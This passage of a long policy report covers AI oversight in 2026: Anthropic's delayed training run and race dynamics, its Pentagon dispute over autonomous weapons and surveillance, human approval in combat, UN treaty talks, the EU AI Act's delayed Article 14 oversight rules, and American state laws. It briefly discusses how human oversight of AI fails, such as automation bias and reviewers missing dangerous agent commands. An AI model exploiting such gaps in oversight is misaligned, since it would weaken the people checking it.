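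Rivals mostly copied measures that required few resources, such as frameworks, which take staff time to write, and filters, which take some computing power. By the end of November, no rival had announced that it would postpone a training run because Anthropic had. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence and asked every frontier developer to promise to forgo building it rather than lose control of it. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI's statement contained no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

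Companies can also copy a rival's retreat from a safety commitment. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, critics asked why any other company should make one. Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition drives a "very real" race to the bottom, but he considers his approach a powerful counterweight.

Amodei also acknowledges a tension in the strategy. A company influences others most when it leads, but a leader's progress speeds up the whole field. In a response to the essay, thezvi argues that Anthropic therefore makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that this is not worth it if even the best practices in the industry are inadequate. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can also set an example from second place, though less powerfully. The main dispute is over how much that lost influence matters. If Anthropic could persuade others almost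 as well from slightly behind, it could accept delays much longer than six weeks.

### Checking a delay from outside

Anthropic is the only source for both the original date of the training run and the new one. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't verify a delay when they never saw the first date and won't see the run begin. The newsletter accepts that there probably was some delay, because a false statement in a stock market filing has legal consequences. Although that gives investors some assurance about what has already happened, it gives competitors little reason to slow down.

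The waiting period has the same weakness. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work, and the line is often unclear. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, can make it both safer and more useful. Amodei suggests that an independent evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say who checks compliance during the 14 days. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he therefore argues for a law.

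Critics also point out that Anthropic postponed a training run that customers couldn't see but didn't delay the products that earned money during the share sale. It released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing the frontier, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

That criticism is fair for 2026, but a delay in pretraining would not affect sales until the finished model was due. Its cost should appear in 2027, if Anthropic's next model arrives later than it would have and a rival's comes first. Even then, outsiders will find it hard to separate the effect of the six-week delay from other causes of delay.

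Another objection concerns the law that Amodei wants. In his response to the essay, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that rules for frontier developers would favour companies with many lawyers and help them shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. A waiting period would delay every developer with the same *k* by the same number of days. But much of the cost of government tests, audits and resident evaluators doesn't depend on a company's size. A developer just reaching the frontier would have to pay for them with far less money than Anthropic has, while one that stayed well behind it would not have to pay.

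## The Pentagon's contracts and human control of weapons

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was about how a customer may use a model it has bought. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement. The limit on weapons is an oversight mechanism because it keeps a person in charge of decisions to use force. One supplier may be unable to maintain such a limit if the customer can buy from others.

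### An ultimatum over two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave military users more freedom than the public, letting them use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but the two limits always applied.

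In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Amodei argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

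Matters got worse because an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but defence officials began to doubt that they could depend on Claude.

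On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or use a defence production law to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

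OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The Pentagon later made agreements with seven companies. Under Hegseth's January order, these agreements should all allow any lawful use.

### Two laws and two courts

In March, the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system, and the other covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

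In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her evidence included an email that Emil Michael, who ran the negotiations for the Pentagon, sent Amodei the day after the formal designation. He wrote that the two sides were "very close here," which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

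The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sided with the Pentagon on the other law. In April, it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the middle of a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation two to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions," but they held that its motives did not matter under this law.

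The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor that openly enforced a restriction officials disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the ruling might cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In late November, the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the wider federal ban remained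 blocked.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

The contract itself was worth at most $100 million a year. Its full value of $200 million is about 0.25 percent of what Anthropic raised from investors in November. If the Pentagon had simply taken its business elsewhere, the loss would have barely affected Anthropic.

The blacklisting threatened far more of Anthropic's revenue. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to weapons.

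That forecast assumed that all the measures would stay in force, but Lin suspended the broadest ones after a month. Government lawyers also described the ban more narrowly than Hegseth had, telling her that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that Anthropic still puts its losses in the billions. That figure is its estimate of business it failed to win, and no court has confirmed it.

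Anthropic kept some of its access to the government. The Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude and used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos. By 20 November, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities."

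The refusal may also have improved Anthropic's reputation. Court records in Washington list fifteen outside briefs filed in its support in April, including one from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. The only outside brief for the government came from a researcher at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. If Amodei is right that companies compete for employees partly on responsible conduct, support from rivals' staff could help Anthropic recruit.

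The D.C. Circuit doubted that the label had done Anthropic much harm, because the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion. The rise shows that a very large company could afford to refuse, though not that refusing helped, since investors were mainly buying into the growth of AI. A start-up that earned half its revenue from defence contractors might quickly have gone out of business.

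### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI presented its agreement as protecting the same principles. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two limits among OpenAI's red lines and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. The contract wording OpenAI published is looser than Anthropic's, but OpenAI kept more technical control.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
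| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Other uses | Subject to a usage policy with few other restrictions | All lawful purposes |
| Enforcement | By contract only | By contract, OpenAI's own filters and staff with security clearance |

The weapons clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules because it applies only where those rules require human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the clause might cover less. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not weaken it. However, the published wording on weapons gives a date for only one policy, in a sentence about testing.

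OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the principle as "human responsibility for the use of force," according to the website techyes. Responsibility is also a weaker requirement than human approval, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets.

The first version of the surveillance clause prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance. OpenAI also said the military's intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use its models. But because the ban covers only intentional surveillance, it doesn't address Anthropic's worry that AI might collect more information about Americans than its user meant to.

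OpenAI's means of enforcement, however, look stronger. Anthropic delivered its models to the Pentagon or its contractors and could not see what the military asked them to do, so it would probably not have known if someone had broken the contract. OpenAI runs its models on remote servers, behind filters that it controls and can update. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the contract doesn't allow. But a model on a server could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network, so the protection depends on how well the filters work and whether OpenAI would block an important customer.

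Amodei called OpenAI's safety measures "safety theater" in a memo to employees, which The Information published and the California court's ruling described. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thezvi calls "all lawful use" highly unusual language for such a contract.

OpenAI might also be a supply-chain risk under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. Like Anthropic, it trains its models to refuse some tasks. It can also change its filters while the military is using them, whereas Anthropic could not change a model it had delivered. The Pentagon evidently objected less to a supplier's technical control than to a contract that prohibited some lawful uses.

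### Replacing the supplier that refuses

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised its concerns. When a customer can choose among equally good suppliers, the least restrictive one determines what the customer can do. One supplier's refusal then prevents a use only if every other capable supplier also refuses. If each of seven suppliers independently had a 90 percent chance of holding to a limit, the chance that all seven would hold to it would be 48 percent (0.9⁷).

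The suppliers were not equally good, however. Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities," and the military kept using it in a war after deciding to replace it. A supplier's refusal can therefore delay the customer and leave it with a somewhat worse product, even if it can't prevent the use the supplier objects to. But the delay ends once the replacement works, and every company that saw what happened to Anthropic now has a reason to be more accommodating. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

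The Pentagon got the right to all lawful uses, but it also accepted OpenAI's filters and the additional surveillance clause, so the least careful supplier did not fully decide the outcome. Anthropic's public refusal may have made it easier for OpenAI to ask for these terms, although OpenAI said the Pentagon shared its aims from the start. There is no public evidence that either company's model has directed a fully autonomous weapon. Whether the military builds one depends mainly on its own policy, since it can use other software if no leading AI company wants to help.

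### The Pentagon's case for setting the rules

The Pentagon had good reasons not to let a supplier set conditions on how it fights. Officials who direct a war answer to the president and the public, while a company's executives answer to shareholders. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology puts military operations at risk even if it does not intend to sabotage them.

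Michael said, for example, that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer under attack can't wait for that. Claude had also refused some government requests involving threat assessments and intercepted messages that described violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). A commander who has planned around a tool needs to know beforehand what it will do.

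Some of the Pentagon's other claims were weaker. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it had no access to a model after delivery. Anthropic could train the next version differently, but the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. In November, Michael said that Anthropic didn't allow its software to be used for weapons development, but RedState lists that among the uses Anthropic had permitted.

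The argument from accountability is strongest when the law already deals with the question. A company that thinks Congress hasn't kept up with the technology can reasonably refuse to sell its product for a lawful purpose, and the government can reasonably buy from someone else. Neither principle requires the government to punish the company in its dealings with other customers.

### Why approval costs more in combat

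When a reviewer in an office is slow, an AI agent gets less done, but the work can usually wait until the next day. In combat, a late approval can be worthless. AI has become essential to the "accelerated tempo of military operations," according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, and this tempo leaves people less time to decide.

Suppose 20 drones will reach a ship in 60 seconds, and an officer needs 10 seconds to judge each one. One officer can approve six shots in that time, so the ship needs four officers. If the enemy sends 40 drones, the ship needs seven. The attacker can therefore force the defender to add officers by sending more drones, and extra drones may be much cheaper than extra officers.

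Remote approval also needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. A drone that needs approval is useless when it loses the link, but one that can choose its own target can keep operating. Both problems give each side a reason to remove the person from the decision, especially if it expects the other side to do so.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, dated January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander might exercise this judgment by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then selects targets itself. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks while a person supervises. In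 the drone example, one officer could switch on the ship's automatic defence and stop it if something went wrong.

The argument from speed applies much less to a strike that officers plan over hours or days. A few minutes of review may do almost no harm then, and misidentifying a house or a person is far worse than wasting a shot at a drone. Large language models such as Claude are too slow for last-second defence, which simpler programs already handle. These models are more likely to help choose targets from large amounts of intelligence, where people have time to check the result. The difficulty is then keeping those people attentive, as it is when people supervise coding agents.

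### The UN talks

Removing human approval can be a prisoner's dilemma for the two sides in a war, and a treaty might let them escape it. Countries have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately.

An expert group set up under the convention produced its final report in time for a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The report contains "elements for an instrument" that could serve as the basis for negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Human Rights Watch and other campaigners wanted the conference to allow one year to negotiate a binding agreement prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. In October, 163 states had backed a call at the UN General Assembly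 to negotiate an instrument.

The UN secretary-general had wanted countries to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The conference instead gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, and the final text says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate," according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

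The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. This is another weakest-link problem, in which the outcome depends on the least willing state rather than the least careful developer. The next round also needs consensus, so a single state could again prevent a binding agreement in 2028.

Countries that want stricter rules could negotiate a separate treaty, as they did for landmines in 1997. No single state could veto such a treaty, but states could decline to join it, as the United States, Russia and China did with the landmine treaty.

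## Europe's delayed oversight rules and the pull of lighter regulation

A government can require human oversight of AI without waiting for a treaty. The European Union did so for many civilian uses in the AI Act of 2024. In July 2026, days before the requirement was due to take effect, the EU postponed it to December 2027. Unfinished technical standards explain much of the delay, though competition may also have contributed.

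### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it serves one of a list of sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness, or if it affects the safety of a product such as a lift or a medical device. The company that develops the system has to design it so that people can effectively oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the current text, these people must be able to:

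- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the human tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, known as automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

How far these duties go depends on how risky the system is and how independently it works. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

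*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that human oversight requires a person who can override the system. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a reviewer who has no real power to overturn its output. The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority.

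Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between developers and deployers. The developer has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the reviewers work for the deployer. Awareness may not be enough to keep reviewers attentive, since most testers in Anthropic's study of coding agents failed to refuse a dangerous command.

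### What compliance costs

Papers on the AI Act often repeat two estimates of the cost of compliance, up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system and up to €400,000. Both are upper limits for the Act in general, so neither measures the cost of human oversight. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17 percent to a study Laurer and colleagues wrote in 2021, three years before the EU adopted the final law. It traces the €400,000, which applies only to some types of system, to a 2024 paper by Koh and colleagues.

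Later papers disagree on what the 17 percent means. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* treats it as a share of the system's total cost, while *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) treats it as an addition to development costs. For a system that costs €1 million to develop, compliance would cost about €205,000 on the first reading and €170,000 on the second. Both figures are estimates, because no company has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules.

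If the cost is largely fixed, it is proportionally highest for small companies. A €400,000 bill adds 40 percent to the cost of a €1 million project but only 0.4 percent to that of a €100 million one.

Deployers also have to pay the people who oversee the AI. Suppose an employer uses AI to screen 10,000 job applications a year and has someone spend five minutes checking each result. That takes 833 hours, or about half of a full-time job. The Act doesn't specify whether someone has to check every result, so the employer's cost depends on what "effectively" turns out to mean.

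### Sixteen more months

Technical standards are supposed to settle such questions. Once the EU has published one, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the law. The standards for high-risk systems were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The proposal would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other guidance, according to a Commission document. The European Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for the high-risk rules.

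| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Lawmakers justify the new dates in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) by saying that standards and authorities were late, and that they expected these delays to raise the cost of compliance significantly. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules," according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reports that the lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered a delay inevitable because companies could not realistically have met the original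 deadline.

The competitiveness argument is that the rules would put European companies at a disadvantage even if every standard were ready, which is a reason to weaken the rules and not just postpone them. The Decoder reports that the package's stated goal was to boost Europe's competitiveness while protecting its citizens. American and European technology companies had lobbied for easier rules. In 2025, 69 percent of the Commission's meetings were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations, according to an analysis by two campaign groups cited in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026).

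The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 alone, which fits the explanation from standards better. The pull of competitiveness is easier to see where lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component, reduced paperwork for smaller companies and moved machinery to a separate set of rules. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who considers the Act excessive, was still disappointed. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only bought itself time.

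Lawmakers also dropped the link between the start dates and the standards. As Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, the new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. Companies could again have to comply without finished standards. If the standards are finished early, people whom an AI system rejects for a job or a loan will still have to wait for the law's protection.

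The delay did little for developers of frontier models. Their duties under a different part of the Act have applied since August 2025, including documenting their models and publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

### Systems sold before the deadline

The delay may do more lasting harm through an exemption for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin has to comply only if its developer significantly changes the design. One sale exempts every later copy of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption in 2030, but a private employer could use an exempt hiring system indefinitely.

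Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that this gives companies a reason to rush their riskiest systems to market, since those have the most obligations to avoid. The exemption existed before the Omnibus, but companies now have 16 more months to use it. It helps most with software that rarely changes. A company that wants to replace the model inside its hiring system every year will probably make a significant change eventually and lose the exemption, although it can postpone improvements to keep it.

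### How regulatory arbitrage works

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the place where the rules on it are lightest. It can weaken oversight in four steps:

1. A government adopts a rule that costs a company a certain amount per year.
2. The company compares this amount with the cost of escaping the rule.
3. If escape is cheaper, the company moves or threatens to.
4. The government loosens the rule to keep the company's jobs and taxes, and other governments loosen theirs to compete.

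How easily a company can avoid a rule by moving depends on what the rule applies to. If a rule covers only models trained in a particular place, a company can avoid it by training elsewhere. But Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* notes that the AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. A company that moves from Paris to Dubai still has to comply if it sells AI in France.

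To avoid the AI Act, a company would have to give up its European customers. If compliance costs €400,000 a year, a company that earns €5 million in Europe will stay, and one that earns €300,000 will leave. The Act is therefore more likely to drive away small suppliers than frontier companies.

A company can also stay and look for gaps in the Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high compliance costs encourage companies to get around as much of the Act as they can, while heavy fines encourage them to follow the letter of it. The paper calls the result "avoision", which lies between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion.

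The EU can protect Europeans from most high-risk systems, whatever the least careful country allows. If another country allows biased hiring software, it mainly harms job applicants there. But a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could harm Europeans even if nobody sold it in Europe.

### Threats to leave and country-by-country compliance

Evidence that AI companies have moved because of oversight rules is thin. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects mostly warnings from people who wanted lighter rules. OpenAI told the US government that regulatory arbitrage would become a problem. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in 2023 that the company might leave the EU, but he soon withdrew the remark, and OpenAI still operates there. Anthropic warned that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but the reason it gave was a shortage of energy.

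In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43 percent of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Tech Nation pointed to shortages of capital and skilled staff. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, likewise blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

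Companies have more often withheld a product than moved their headquarters. In 2024, Meta kept new Llama models that could process images out of the EU, saying European regulation was unpredictable. Sometimes companies change the product instead. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added privacy information and age checks and restored the service within about a month. Both disputes were largely about personal data, so they don't show how companies will respond to a requirement for human oversight.

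Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and several governments opened investigations. X, the social network where Grok runs, then announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for users in every country. But it stopped Grok from generating new images of real people in such clothing only where those images were illegal.

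The scandal also made European law stricter. Agence Europe links it to a new ban in the Omnibus on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as general ones whose developers could have foreseen the problem and didn't take reasonable precautions. Although the Omnibus relaxed other rules to help business, one company's carelessness led the EU to impose this ban on all of that company's rivals too.

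### When one market's rules spread

A strict rule in a large market can also raise standards elsewhere, which Bradford named the Brussels effect. A company that can't afford to leave the European market will follow the European rule everywhere if doing so costs less than maintaining a separate version of its product for Europe.

Some parts of Article 14 should spread beyond Europe more easily than others. Once a developer has built a stop button and a screen that explains the system's output, it can include them in every copy at almost no cost. Reviewers, however, have to be paid for every decision. If a review costs €1 and a company's customers make a million decisions a year outside Europe, those customers save €1 million by skipping review. European law could therefore lead developers to include oversight tools in systems worldwide, while only decisions in Europe are reviewed by people.

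A developer normally trains one model for all countries, so a rule about training is likely to affect users everywhere. But a company can easily switch on a filter country by country, as X did with its limits on Grok. Nobody knows yet how far the high-risk duties will spread, because they have not begun to apply.

### Abiri's case against deregulating to win

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that countries make themselves less safe when they drop safety rules to win an AI race, a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Each country gives up oversight to get ahead, its rivals do the same, and all of them end up exposed to dangerous systems without a lasting lead. The policy makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first brings more security than hasty development destroys.

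Abiri's evidence that leads in AI don't last is fairly strong. On a website where people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Lower computing costs, published models and researchers who change jobs help rivals catch up. More recently, a Chinese model nearly matched Claude Mythos at exploiting software flaws after about eight months.

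But a short lead is easier to lose, and a few months could matter much more if AI soon speeds up its own development. Abiri accepts that giving up safety rules might be rational if even a one-year lead were decisive, so this premise can't be settled separately from the one about security.

Abiri shows that regulation can be quick and predictable. The US drug regulator's median review time for new medicines fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months after Congress let it charge companies fees and set deadlines. British financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised 15 percent more money. Abiri also cites environmental rules that led companies to innovate.

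This evidence supports well-designed rules over badly designed ones, but it doesn't show that rules impose little burden. A ten-month review is faster than a 27-month one but slower than no review. The financial start-ups had to obtain authorisation anyway, so supervised testing eased a burden they already had. Abiri also cites the American banking reforms after the 2008 crisis as rules that went wrong. He says they cost banks more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. Anthropic's inexpensive filters are better evidence that AI oversight can impose little burden, though they are only one kind of oversight.

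Abiri's point that China regulates too is more convincing. Since 2023, it has required security assessments for chatbots offered to the public, and Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months. An American developer that accepts some review may therefore be competing with Chinese developers that are also reviewed. But China has also moved toward lighter rules, dropping a plan to license every such service in advance. Reuters judged the final rules far less onerous than the draft.

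Supporters of deregulation make their best case on security. If the alternative to American leadership is an authoritarian government with better cyberweapons and surveillance, a democracy may reasonably accept some risk to stay ahead. US Vice President JD Vance made this argument in Paris in 2025, warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

Abiri replies that a country racing to develop AI without safeguards also endangers itself. Its models may help criminals attack its own networks or make biological weapons, and the models may eventually become impossible to control. Rivals gain the same capabilities within months.

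This reply works well for rules against catastrophes, since a country that drops them endangers itself along with everyone else. It works less well for rules on hiring or credit, because dropping those may be unfair to a country's own citizens but doesn't arm its enemies. Abiri also treats regulation largely as a single choice, but a government could keep strict tests for biological weapons and drop paperwork that protects nobody.

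### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

A government that keeps its rules but makes them weak may also do harm. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer of a general-purpose AI model and a downstream company that adapts it for a particular use, such as writing clinical notes. The developer brings the product to a safety level *b*₀, and the downstream company then raises it to *b*₁. Each company's costs grow with the square of the safety it adds. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals *b*₁. If the two share the revenue equally, their payoffs are:

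- Developer: *b*₁/2 − *b*₀²
- Downstream company: *b*₁/2 − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

Without any rules, each company adds 0.25, and the final safety level is 0.5. Each earns 0.25 − 0.0625, or about 0.19.

Suppose the government now requires the downstream company to reach a safety level of 0.4, which is below the product's current level of 0.5. The developer can then add no safety and rely on the downstream company to do the minimum. The downstream company will do so because it still makes a small profit after raising safety from 0 to 0.4. The developer earns 0.20 instead of 0.19, and the final safety level falls to 0.4.

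The table applies the paper's formulas to other rules, with revenue still shared equally.

| Required safety level | Final safety | Developer earns | Downstream company earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the downstream company | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the downstream company | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the downstream company | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

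Strict rules for both companies double the level of safety and increase both companies' profits. The companies could not have achieved this with a promise alone, because once the developer had raised safety to 0.5, the downstream company would have earned more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1. The law makes the promise credible, so each company can invest without fear that the other will do less.

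Laufer and colleagues proved that in this version of the model, some weak rule on the downstream company alone will backfire however the two companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They found both effects again in nearly 50,000 simulated games in which companies chose performance as well as safety. Rules backfired when they were slightly weaker than what companies would have done anyway and applied mainly to the downstream company.

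The richer outcome depends on customers recognising safety and paying for it, and Askell and colleagues doubted that AI customers could do this. The model also doesn't include a rival developer in a country without rules. It therefore shows that regulation can solve a problem between a developer and its business partners, but not that a regulated industry would keep up with an unregulated one.

The AI Act covers both developers of general-purpose models and companies that build high-risk systems, such as hiring or medical software. Until December 2027, however, most of the duties on high-risk systems don't apply, while those on general-purpose models do. In the theoretical model, a rule for the developer alone raises safety, but by less than rules for both. The combination to avoid is a light duty on those companies and none on the developers whose models they use.

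### Three American states and Congress

Three large American states have adopted similar laws on frontier AI. They might have been expected to compete by loosening their rules, because moving between states is much easier than moving between countries. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

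A developer that serves all three states can satisfy them all by meeting the strictest version of each requirement. For example, a report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. The strictest state can therefore set the practice for the whole country. Lighter rules still had some pull, since New York's governor weakened the state's bill to bring it closer to California's before signing it.

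Companies have asked the federal government to override, or preempt, state AI laws. Abiri reports that OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state rules could undermine American leadership, and that Google wanted one national framework for frontier models. A single set of rules would save companies some legal work, and a federal law as strict as the strictest state law would preserve the protection that state laws provide.

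In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. Supporters argued that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The ban would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal safety rules. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

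## Open-weight models without safeguards

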